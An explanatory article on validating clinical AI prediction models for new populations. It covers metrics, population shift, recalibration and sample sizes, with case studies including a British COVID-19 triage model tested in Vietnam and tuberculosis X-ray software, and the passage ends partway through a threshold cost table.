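# Who should validate a clinical AI model before it is used in a new population

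## What validating a clinical model for a new population involves

A clinical AI model estimates, from a patient's images, test results or records, how likely that patient is to have a disease or to suffer a later event, such as death in hospital. Developers build the model by fitting it to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Validation means measuring how well the finished model performs on patients whose data were not used to build it. The result depends a good deal on who those patients are, because diseases, equipment and record-keeping vary between hospitals, and more so between countries. Any difference between the patients and data used to build a model and those it is later used on is called population shift.

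Suppose a company offers a district hospital a model for reading chest X-rays, and a study showing that it did well at a university hospital abroad. Somebody still has to test whether it works on the district hospital's patients. That could be the developer that built the model, the deployer (the hospital, clinic or health programme that will use it), or a third party, such as a public institute that tests products for many buyers.

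### What each party is in a position to test

The developer has the model and its training data, so it can retrain the model, check which kinds of patient were scarce in the data, and carry out subgroup testing, which measures performance separately for groups such as women, older people or people with HIV. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, urge researchers to test subgroups and publish the groups in which a model does badly. They also suspect that developers are less likely to publish poor results for their own models. Developers also usually have no data from the buyer's hospital.

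The deployer has those data, because they come from its own patients, scanners, laboratory and record system. Helsedirektoratet, the Norwegian directorate of health, therefore makes the deployer responsible for clinical validation, and warns that a CE mark (the European sign of conformity for a product) does not show that a model will perform well on a particular hospital's patients, equipment and examination protocols. But deployers often cannot inspect the model's workings, which suppliers keep secret for commercial reasons, and they often need the supplier's help to run the test. A hospital with only one set of patients also has trouble telling whether a disappointing result is specific to its site.

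In shared evaluation, a third party compares several models on the same patients, and many buyers use the results. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found wide support for leaving external tests to independent researchers. But such tests are scarce. Collins and colleagues attribute this to journals' limited interest in publishing them, weak incentives for outsiders, and developers who do not release their models. A shared test set also comes from particular hospitals, which may be no more like the buyer's than the developer's were.

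### Internal, external and local validation

Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, such as records the developer held back. It catches overfitting, where a model has learned quirks of its training records that do not recur in other patients. External validation uses data from a different place or institution. Local revalidation tests the model with the patients, equipment and records of the site or programme that will use it, both before use and at intervals afterwards.

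Health Education England, which trained staff for the National Health Service, described local testing as a limited further round of external validation that a buyer may ask for when the existing evidence is inconclusive. The people it interviewed said that most models offered to the service had been validated internally but few had been tested externally by a third party, which British approval rules did not then require.

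An external test is more useful to a hospital when the test's patients and setting closely resemble its own. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) give the example of T-MACS, a model that estimates the risk of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Researchers built it on data from one hospital in Manchester and tested it in others in the same city. That test is of limited value to a hospital in London. A further test in Australia and New Zealand provides little evidence about how the model would perform in British hospitals, though it would matter a lot to an Australian one. Sperrin and colleagues therefore recommend calling a model "validated" only for a stated population and setting.

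Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, go further and argue that no number of favourable tests can permanently validate a model, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. For example, researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, it ranked patients by risk reasonably well. For any new site, however, the plausible ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the next hospital to adopt the model might see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many.

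Not every hospital has to validate a model from scratch. Sperrin and colleagues accept thorough internal validation as enough when the training data are plentiful and come from the population in which the model will be used. Helsedirektoratet allows a lighter local test when another institution with similar patients, identical equipment and comparable protocols has already validated the system. In both cases someone must first establish the similarity, and Sperrin and colleagues call any remaining difference the "validation gap". Some researchers would rather stop making external validation a condition for deployment and use recurring local validation instead.

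### How testers score a model

Testers need a reference standard, the test or expert judgement that they take as the truth. It may be a laboratory culture, a biopsy or a panel of doctors, and it can be unreliable. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists checked the same 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and all agreed on 52.

Most models produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which something happens, such as a referral or a further test. Once a hospital has set a threshold, it can measure the model's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model clears. A doctor seeing a flagged patient needs to know how likely that patient is to be ill, which neither figure gives. That likelihood is the positive predictive value,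 the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends on how common the disease is.

A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be applied to 1,000 people in each of two populations, one where 10% have the disease and one where 1% do.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 990 |
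| Of these, flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

The model is the same in both columns, but the clinic sends two people for a confirmatory test to find one case at 10% prevalence, and twelve at 1%. These figures follow from the odds of disease, which a positive result multiplies by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 10% prevalence, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, and at 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11.

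All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold, but AUROC (which some papers call the c-statistic) doesn't require one. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model could rank patients perfectly while estimating every patient's risk at double its true value.

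Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, covers that second kind of error. A model can keep ranking patients well for years while its calibration worsens. Van Calster and colleagues describe the case of EuroSCORE, a model of deaths after heart surgery, which kept an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A surgeon who used those predictions to decide whom to operate on would have turned away patients because their risk was overestimated, and a report giving only AUROC would not have revealed the problem. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends looking first at ranking, calibration and whether the model leads to better decisions,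 and notes that researchers report calibration less often than ranking.

### Four ways in which populations differ

**Disease prevalence.** Prevalence varies even between hospitals that treat the same complaint. Van Calster and colleagues studied ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries, and found that 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. If only prevalence changes, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but predictive values change as shown in the table above, and the predicted risks become too high or too low.

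Prevalence seldom changes alone. Specialist centres also see a different sort of patient, and the ovarian models ranked patients slightly better at the cancer centres, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

**Case mix** is the range and severity of conditions among the people tested, including those without the target disease. Advanced disease is easier to detect, so severity affects sensitivity. Specificity depends on which other conditions are present. For example, chest X-rays of people with old lung scars will produce more false alarms than those of healthy recruits.

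*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which a family doctor finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. The second tested a cross-section of the general population and found 72% and 92%. At 10% prevalence, a positive result would be correct 78% of the time by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's. Distinguishing plainly ill patients from plainly well ones is easier than the doctor's task. The table above held sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence fell, but in Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations they can shift by as much as 30% as prevalence changes.

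Case mix also affects how well a model ranks patients, because similar patients are harder to rank. An external test of 104 cardiovascular models found a median AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 in the developers' own data. Adjusting for the more uniform patients in the test raised the median to 0.68, so Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to case mix. That third does not reflect a fault in the models, but they still rank the deployer's patients less well.

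**Measurement.** Cameras, scanners, laboratory kits and record systems all affect the data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, and to 0.52, close to chance, when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from the circumstances in which the hospital took the X-rays, so a hospital with different scanners and practices could not rely on it. Better equipment does not remove the risk, because a model can perform worse when predictors are measured more strictly than in its training data.

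The most basic problem is that the new population's records may lack fields the model uses. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes five models for chronic kidney disease that reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on held-back data from their own source. On a second set of patients, whose records lacked seven of the 24 input fields, they scored between 0.48 and 0.58. The second set had only 100 patients and a much lower prevalence of the disease (23.7% versus 62.5%), so the result shows that a model's performance can drop sharply but is not an estimate of how these models would perform in a clinic.

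**The relation between findings and disease** can change. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray that a doctor might have read as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish two forms of this change. The disease may appear differently in the body in different populations, or the experts who supply the reference standard may label the same image differently because they trained elsewhere or use another grading scale.

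The technical literature has other names for these changes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) uses "label shift" for a change in prevalence, "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs and "concept shift" for a change in what the inputs mean.

### Telling the shifts apart

A deployer that tests a model and gets a single poor score does not know which of these caused it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out that splits the work between developer and deployer. The developer uses its own data to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record and then rebuilds it. The less a record resembles the training data, the worse the network rebuilds it. The deployer can therefore use the autoencoder to group local patients by how closely they resemble the developer's,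 without seeing the developer's records, and then score the model on each group.

If a model fails only on patients unlike those in its training data, the cause is a difference in patient mix. Failure on patients like those in the training data is more worrying, since it points to overfitting or to a changed relation between findings and disease. The team tested this distinction on Dutch registry data with models predicting death after a heart-valve procedure. Some settings with poor overall scores included groups in which a model did as well as in its original population, while some with acceptable overall scores included groups in which it did badly.

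Sorting and scoring of this kind needs patients with known outcomes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, identify shifts without known outcomes by comparing incoming images with a reference set. Their results suggest that hospitals that monitor only the model's scores could miss some shifts. Score monitoring detected changes in prevalence well, but with 250 mammography exams it detected a change of scanners only 25% of the time. Nearly all the methods that compared the images themselves detected it at least 80% of the time.

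### Which repair suits which shift

| What differs | What a local test tends to show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | AUROC holds, predicted risks are off | Recalibration, then a new threshold |
| Case mix | Sensitivity and specificity move, AUROC may fall | Recalibration and a new threshold if the ranking is still good enough, otherwise transfer learning |
| Measurement | AUROC falls, sometimes to chance | Standardised inputs or transfer learning; rejection if essential fields are missing |
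| Relation of findings to disease | AUROC falls, or errors gather around one condition | Fresh labels and retraining, or rejection |

Changing the threshold is the easiest fix. In the example with 1% prevalence, the clinic might raise the threshold until specificity reached 99%. If sensitivity then dropped to 60%, the model would flag about 16 people per 1,000 instead of 108, and six of them would be ill. It would also miss four of the ten cases. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what a confirmatory test costs, which the deployer knows better than the developer does.

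Recalibration changes the scores themselves. In its usual form it takes the log-odds of the old prediction *p* and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local data:

log-odds(new *p*) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(old *p*)

The intercept *a* raises or lowers every predicted risk, and the slope *b* spreads the risks out or brings them closer together. A model that is already well calibrated needs *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If only prevalence differs, a hospital can work out the correction from an estimate of local prevalence, without labelled patients. A predicted risk of 50% in a population with 10% prevalence becomes 8% in one with 1%, by the same odds calculation as before. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this correction on 30 medical imaging tasks. It kept calibration error close to zero and reduced the penalty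 for wrong decisions by 25% on average. Only one of 53 earlier papers using the same datasets mentioned recalibration.

A hospital whose local test shows an AUROC of 0.60 cannot raise it by changing the threshold or recalibrating the model, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose two patients with a disease score 0.8 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the model ranks three correctly, so AUROC is 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers sensitivity from 100% to 50% and raises specificity from 50% to 100%, but the ranking stays the same. Recalibration with a positive slope also preserves the ranking, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out.

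If a model still ranks patients well in a new population, recalibration can greatly improve its risk estimates. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* reports on a model for sorting sick children in facilities with few resources. At two hospitals, the model ranked children well, with AUROCs of 0.826 and 0.784, but greatly overestimated their risk. Changing the intercept cut every child's predicted odds by more than 70% and improved calibration at both hospitals. At the first hospital, the calibration slope was 0.72, which means the predictions were also too extreme, and changing the intercept alone could not correct that.

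If a model no longer ranks patients well by risk in the new population, someone has to change it. One way is transfer learning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of local data. For simpler statistical models, the equivalent is to re-estimate the weight of each predictor. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC fell to 0.60 in an external test on 87,662 deliveries and recovered to 0.75 after local refitting. Few deployers have that much data. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports that refitting a model on 250 newly labelled people lowered AUROC by about 0.04 compared with leaving it unchanged, because a typical sample of that size held only 19 to 27 suicide attempts.

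The wrong correction can also do harm. Recalibrating a model for a different prevalence assumes that nothing else has changed, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that doing so when the real cause is a new scanner can badly damage both calibration and clinical performance. If the relation between findings and disease has changed, Castro and colleagues see no general correction without strong assumptions or, where the experts' labels differ, relabelling. It is then sensible to reject the model, as it is when the hospital does not record the data the model needs.

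A deployer can make some of these repairs without the developer. It can set a threshold, if the product allows it, and recalibrate the model with a modest amount of local data. Transfer learning usually requires the developer's help because it needs access to the model's internals.

### How many patients a test needs

Sensitivity is a proportion, so the number of patients needed to estimate it follows from a standard formula:

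*n* = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / *d*²

Here *S* is the sensitivity the testers expect, *d* is the margin of error they will accept on either side, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With *S* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.05, *n* is about 139 people with the disease. To work out how many unselected patients they must screen to find that many, the testers divide *n* by the prevalence, as *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* (Malhotra and Indrayan, 2010) explains. That means screening about 1,390 people at 10% prevalence and about 13,900 at 1%. When the disease is uncommon, estimating specificity takes fewer patients than estimating sensitivity. The same formula gives 139 people without the disease, whom a clinic with 10% prevalence will find among its first 155 or so patients.

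Everyone screened needs the reference standard as well as the model, or nobody will know who was ill. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of people needed, and testing subgroups multiplies it again. If a fifth of the people with the disease belong to a subgroup, a five-point margin of error for that subgroup requires screening about 6,950 people at 10% prevalence. Recruiting known cases from a specialist ward and healthy people from elsewhere would make the model look more accurate than it is, as the same kind of comparison did in Usher-Smith and colleagues' first report, even though it takes less effort.

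Checking calibration requires a large enough sample. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each on 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients to whom the model gave a risk below 5%, the apparent true risk varied across the tests from 0% to about 30%, purely by chance. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a full calibration curve. Riley and colleagues regard even these numbers as a starting point.

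A hospital that sees 30 cases of a disease a year would need more than four years to collect the 139 required to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points. It could accept a margin of ten points, which requires only 35 cases, but then the true sensitivity could be as low as 80% when the measured figure is 90%. It could also pool patients with neighbouring hospitals, which would be faster but would give the average sensitivity across the group rather than its own.

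## A British COVID-19 model in Vietnam, and how far performance falls elsewhere

Whether a local test is worth that much effort depends partly on how much a model's performance drops when it is used somewhere new. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024) measured one steep drop. They trained a COVID-19 triage model on data from Oxford and tested it at four British hospital trusts, including Oxford's own, and at two infectious-disease hospitals in Vietnam.

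The model uses a patient's first blood tests and vital signs to estimate whether the patient has COVID-19, so that staff can separate likely cases before a laboratory result arrives. At the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford, an earlier version produced results a median of nearly seven hours sooner than PCR, the laboratory test for the virus. It also ruled out COVID-19 in 58.5% of the uninfected patients whom doctors had triaged as suspected cases. Faster triage would also help Vietnamese hospitals that were short of beds and ventilators.

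### From Oxford to Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi

The training data came from 114,957 visits to Oxford's hospitals before the pandemic, when no patient could have had COVID-19, and 701 confirmed cases from the first wave. The British test data covered 72,223 patients from Oxford's second wave and from Birmingham, Portsmouth and Bedfordshire. The Vietnamese data covered 3,431 patients at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi.

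The first obstacle was that the Vietnamese registry held only 14 of the 25 measurements in the British data, partly because its two hospitals do not routinely run some of the blood tests on admission. The team therefore trained a version that needed only those 14. Even in Britain, this version's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.82, down from between 0.86 and 0.89 in earlier studies. The missing measurements included two white-cell counts that had strongly influenced the original model's predictions.

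The team tried three types of model. The best in Vietnam, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi. The Hanoi result is indistinguishable from guessing.

The team had set the model's threshold to catch 85% of cases. In Ho Chi Minh City the model flagged 91% of patients who had COVID-19, but also 86% of those who did not (a specificity of 0.139). In Hanoi it flagged 83% of patients with COVID-19 and 84% of those without (a specificity of 0.159). By the odds calculation in the previous section, a flag in Ho Chi Minh City raised the probability of disease from 74.7% to about 76%. In Hanoi a flagged patient was very slightly less likely to have COVID-19 than the average patient on the ward. Someone who looked only at sensitivity would have missed this and concluded that the model did better in Ho Chi Minh City than in Oxford, where it caught 72% of cases.

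The developers found this failure themselves, working with the two hospitals on past records, so no patient's care depended on the result. The work still required people who could extract the registry data, match its fields to the British ones and check the units. One haemoglobin value was recorded as 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life and was probably a measurement in grams per decilitre entered in the wrong unit. Yang and colleagues kept such values, reasoning that a model in real use would receive them too.

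### What the remedies achieved

The team tried three remedies. The table gives the neural network's AUROC at each hospital.

| Approach | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 | The 14 shared measurements |
| Missing measurements filled in | 0.590 | 0.522 | British patients' data with all 25 measurements; a programmer; no local diagnoses |
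| Transfer learning in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 | The Oxford model's internals; about 730 local patients with known diagnoses; machine-learning skills |
| Transfer learning in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 | The same, with about 640 patients |
| Training from scratch in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 | About 730 local patients with known diagnoses; machine-learning skills |
| Training from scratch in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 | The same, with about 640 patients |

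The team filled in each Vietnamese patient's 11 missing measurements by finding the British patients most similar on the 14 shared measurements and combining their values. It then used a version of the model trained on all 25 measurements. AUROC barely changed, and the gain in Hanoi could have been due to chance. This is not surprising, because values borrowed from British patients can add little information about a Vietnamese patient who never had those blood tests. Specificity rose to 0.465 and 0.353 at the two hospitals, but sensitivity fell to about 0.66 at both.

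For transfer learning, the team took the earliest 40% of a hospital's patients and used half of them to continue training the Oxford model and the other half to set a new threshold. It then tested the adapted model on that hospital's later patients and on everyone at the other hospital. This gave the best scores in Ho Chi Minh City, and adding the filled-in measurements raised them by another one to three points at most, which again could have been chance. But the adapted model was still a weak triage tool. Its specificity in Ho Chi Minh City stayed at around 0.4, so it would have flagged about six in ten patients without COVID-19.

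Training from scratch used the same local patients but no British data. Transfer learning beat it by 0.043 in Ho Chi Minh City, but there was no reliable difference in Hanoi when each model learned from Hanoi's own patients. A hospital that has already collected labelled data on several hundred patients and hired someone to train a model may therefore gain only modestly from the developer's help. Most of the expense is for local data and skills, which both approaches require. Running the finished model is much cheaper, and Yang and colleagues suggest an offline version where a doctor types in the 14 values.

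### Is this the effect of moving to a poorer country?

The study cannot establish that performance fell because the model was moved from a rich country to a poorer one, since the patients also differed. Between 65% and 75% of the Vietnamese patients had COVID-19, compared with 4% to 12% of the British ones. This difference in prevalence would not by itself lower AUROC, and case mix is a more likely cause. The British data covered people who came through emergency departments for all sorts of reasons, while the Vietnamese data came from intensive care units at hospitals that mainly took severe COVID-19 cases by referral. Patients there without COVID-19 usually had another serious infection. Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is harder to distinguish from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg.

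Models trained from scratch on Vietnamese patients reached an AUROC of only about 0.66 in the hospitals where they were trained, which also suggests that the task was harder there. This evidence is tentative because these models had few patients to learn from. Unreliable diagnoses seem a less likely explanation. Hanoi's records often did not specify which COVID-19 test a patient had taken, but the AUROC was no better among patients with a confirmed PCR result (0.492).

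To separate the effect of the country from that of the ward, researchers would need to test the Oxford model in another setting, such as a British infectious-disease unit or the emergency department of a general hospital in Vietnam. The Vietnamese result is good evidence against using the model in these two hospitals, but much weaker evidence about Vietnamese hospitals in general.

Statistical matching can partly substitute for such a comparison where none exists. Azizmalayeri and colleagues, whose method of sorting patients by similarity appeared in the previous section, also use similarity to estimate how a model would have scored if the new hospital had seen the developer's mix of patients. They give more weight to the new hospital's patients who resemble those in the developer's data, until the two groups match. If the model's error then returns to its original level, the patient mix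 explains the gap. Otherwise, the gap has another cause.

They tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals, each time building a model on four hospitals and testing it on the fifth. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). In four of the five tests, the model did worse at the new hospital. Matching shrank or removed the gap in three of these tests, but a larger gap remained in the fourth. So poor external results had different causes at different hospitals, even within one rich country and for one procedure.

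A favourable matched result is more reassuring to the developer than to the new hospital, which must also treat unusual patients. At three of the Dutch hospitals, a substantial share of patients were unlike those in the development data, and the model's errors were considerably higher for them. Azizmalayeri and colleagues would ideally adapt the model for those hospitals. At the other two, which had few such patients, they would allow the model unchanged, with a filter that withholds predictions for those patients.

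It is unclear how much matching would have helped explain the results in Vietnam. The method works only if enough patients at the new hospital resemble the original ones, and it can match only on what the records contain. The 14 shared measurements don't include why a patient came to hospital, which was probably the most important difference.

### Other models that moved

Yang and colleagues could at least run their model after dropping 11 measurements. Most COVID-19 prognostic models do not get that far in poorer countries. Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, set out to test such models on World Health Organization records of 11,338 hospital patients in India and eight African countries. They found 144 eligible models and had to exclude 140:

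- 35 had a high risk of bias in how their developers had chosen patients or predictors.
- 94 needed predictors, such as blood values or scans, that the records lacked entirely or for more than 80% of patients.
- 11 came without enough detail to calculate a patient's risk, and their developers did not supply it when asked.

The most common of these problems is also the easiest to find, because a hospital can compare a model's list of inputs with its own admission records before it collects data on any test patients.

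The four remaining models ranked patients fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.84, but their calibration was poor. The model with the highest AUROC was also the furthest off in predicting the number of deaths, with 4.36 times as many patients dying as it predicted. Damen and colleagues advise against using any of the four in these countries without updating them. A simple divide between rich and poor countries does not explain these results either. Three of the four models came from China, and the one that reached 0.84 in these nine countries had an AUROC of only 0.70 in an earlier study of 18 middle- and high-income countries.

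Equipment seems to have mattered more than national income in a study of fetal ultrasound. Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, trained a model on images from 1,792 patients in Spain to recognise which part of the fetus a scan shows, such as the head, abdomen or femur. Without modification, the model scored an AUROC above 0.95 in Denmark and about 0.98 in Algeria, where the clinics used a similar protocol and a scanner from the same manufacturer as most of the Spanish ones. It scored lower and less consistently in Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda. The team then retrained only the last four layers of the network on local images, and performance peaked with images from four to six patients per country. In Malawi, the adapted model reached 0.992, compared with 0.933 for a model trained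 only on local images.

That is far less data than the several hundred patients used in Vietnam, but recognising a femur is much easier than diagnosing a disease, and any trained sonographer can supply the labels. Each African country contributed only 25 patients, and the team kept half of them for testing, so the near-perfect scores come from testing on about a dozen people per country.

Performance can also fall between places with similar incomes. In *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, Duta, Kariuki and colleagues (2025) built epilepsy models on data from 5,108 people at five sites in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. The models rely on eight questions, such as whether the person bites their tongue or loses contact with their surroundings during an episode. The median AUROC was 0.94 at the site where a model was built and 0.91 at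 the others, but the change varied widely between sites. Models from Kilifi in Kenya fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while those from the Tanzanian and Ghanaian sites did slightly better at other sites than at their own.

For six of the eight questions, a "yes" counted towards epilepsy in some sites' models and against it in others. Appearing dazed was the most commonly reported symptom among people with seizures at the Ugandan site and one of the least common at the Tanzanian one, perhaps because people describe seizures differently. When the team moved the Kilifi model to other sites, its accuracy fell by 0.38 with a threshold of 20% but by only 0.05 with one of 80%. A programme that kept the original threshold could have blamed the model for an error that a new threshold would largely have fixed. Tuberculosis programmes have the same problem with X-ray software. Training on four sites together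 raised the median AUROC at the fifth from 0.90 to 0.92, but slightly lowered performance at the sites that supplied the data.

Some models have moved between countries with little loss:

- *Cirrhosis.* A model predicting death among hospital patients, built on 7,239 people at 115 centres, scored 0.859 on 28,670 American veterans, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. That was higher than its overall 0.815 in the original data. Within those data, though, it scored 0.768 in low- and lower-middle-income countries and 0.867 in upper-middle-income ones, and 96% of the veterans were men.
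- *Breast cancer.* Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer in low- and middle-income countries*, cite a model of response to one class of drugs that fell only from 0.996 in American data to 0.980 in a Chinese group.
- *Parkinson's disease.* *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model that was 96.4% accurate on its original research dataset and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in Jammu, India. Some models that used speech or handwriting did much worse elsewhere. One handwriting model dropped from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages it had not been trained on.

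A non-diagnostic experiment suggests the same thing. *Lost in Translation*, by Bachina, Garin and colleagues, found that American models for estimating sex and age from chest X-rays still worked on most datasets from other countries, but that the predictions of race models bore little relation to national census figures. Models may transfer better when they read anatomy through similar machines than when they depend on language, self-report or local categories. The examples are too few and too varied for a hospital to rely on this instead of testing the model.

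### The usual size of the fall, and where researchers have looked

The falls in Vietnam, of more than 0.2 and nearly 0.3 from the model's score in Oxford, were unusually large. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 had been externally validated. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower in the external data. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

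The 0.037 average is a poor guide to how a model will perform at any one hospital, and a worse one for a hospital in a poorer country. Of the 84 studies, 77 used American data, and 36 used only data from two public American datasets, so much of the average reflects moves between American hospitals. For hypertension models, *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* gives typical losses of 0.05 to 0.10. The most widely tested of these models, from the Framingham study in the United States, has scored from 0.537 to 0.840 in 17 validations.

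In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) used 171 studies covering 209,772 patients to compare the accuracy of models that had reached clinical use with that of doctors on the same cases. In the country or city where they were developed, the models were right 82.9% of the time and the doctors 77.3%. Elsewhere, the models were right 74.1% of the time and the doctors 76.3%, a difference that could be chance. These results suggest that a buyer abroad should not count on the advantage over doctors reported at home. However, the drop of almost nine points does not measure how a given model's accuracy changes when it moves, because the two sets of results come from different studies of different diseases.

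None of the patient groups came from a low-income country, and only about eight came from lower-middle-income countries. In the latter groups, the models were right 76.7% of the time and the doctors 82.2%. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference and argue that a model that only matches doctors could still be useful where specialists are scarce. But so few groups are not enough to rule out a real deficit of five points or more. Chen and colleagues also caution that matching doctors in overstretched hospitals may be too easy a test, and they want local validation against objective clinical standards before deployment.

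Their search ended in January 2024, but other reviews show a similar gap. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 3,106 studies, of which 75.3% took place in high-income countries and three in low-income ones. Only 47 mentioned external validation. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* found 144 externally validated studies, 100 of them in China and almost none in lower-middle- or low-income countries. For dementia risk, *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* found 36 validation studies, none of them in lower-middle- or low-income countries. A health programme in Niger or Malawi will usually not find a published test on patients like its own, so it cannot use the lighter local check that Helsedirektoratet allows when a similar hospital has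 already tested the model.

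## Tuberculosis X-ray software and the choice of a local threshold

The World Health Organization (WHO) endorses software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and tells each tuberculosis programme to choose its own threshold. A programme that finds no published test of the software on patients like its own can still follow a published method for running one. This makes tuberculosis screening the most developed case of local revalidation by the deployer.

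Tuberculosis of the lungs often shows on an X-ray before the patient feels ill, but many of the worst-affected countries are short of radiologists. In 2021 WHO first recommended software that reads these X-rays, and it has kept the recommendation (WHO, 2025). Programmes may use the software in place of human readers for people aged 15 or over, for screening (looking for disease in a population, whether or not people have symptoms) and for triage (sorting patients who have come to a clinic). The recommendation is conditional, and Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond overall accuracy* that it rests on low-certainty evidence and sets no universal threshold.

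### From X-ray to sputum test

The software, known as computer-aided detection, runs a digital X-ray through a neural network and produces a score from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1, depending on the product. A higher score means the lungs look more like those of someone with tuberculosis. The score is not a probability, so a score of 50 out of 100 does not mean a 50% chance of disease. People who score above the programme's threshold give a sputum sample, usually for Xpert, an automated molecular test for the bacteria. People who score below it usually get no further test unless they have symptoms or a doctor overrules the software.

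In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of different thresholds in South African communities. They used CAD4TB, a Dutch product that scores X-rays from 0 to 100, and modelled 10,000 people, 100 of whom had tuberculosis.

| Who gets a sputum test | Tests | Cases found | Total cost | Cost per case found and treated |
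|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $305,338 | $4,698 |
| Scores above 5 | 5,545 | 59 | $220,036 | $3,745 |
| Scores above 24 | 2,987 | 50 | $145,636 | $2,940 |
| Scores above 50 | 1,082 | 40 | $89,086 | $2,207 |

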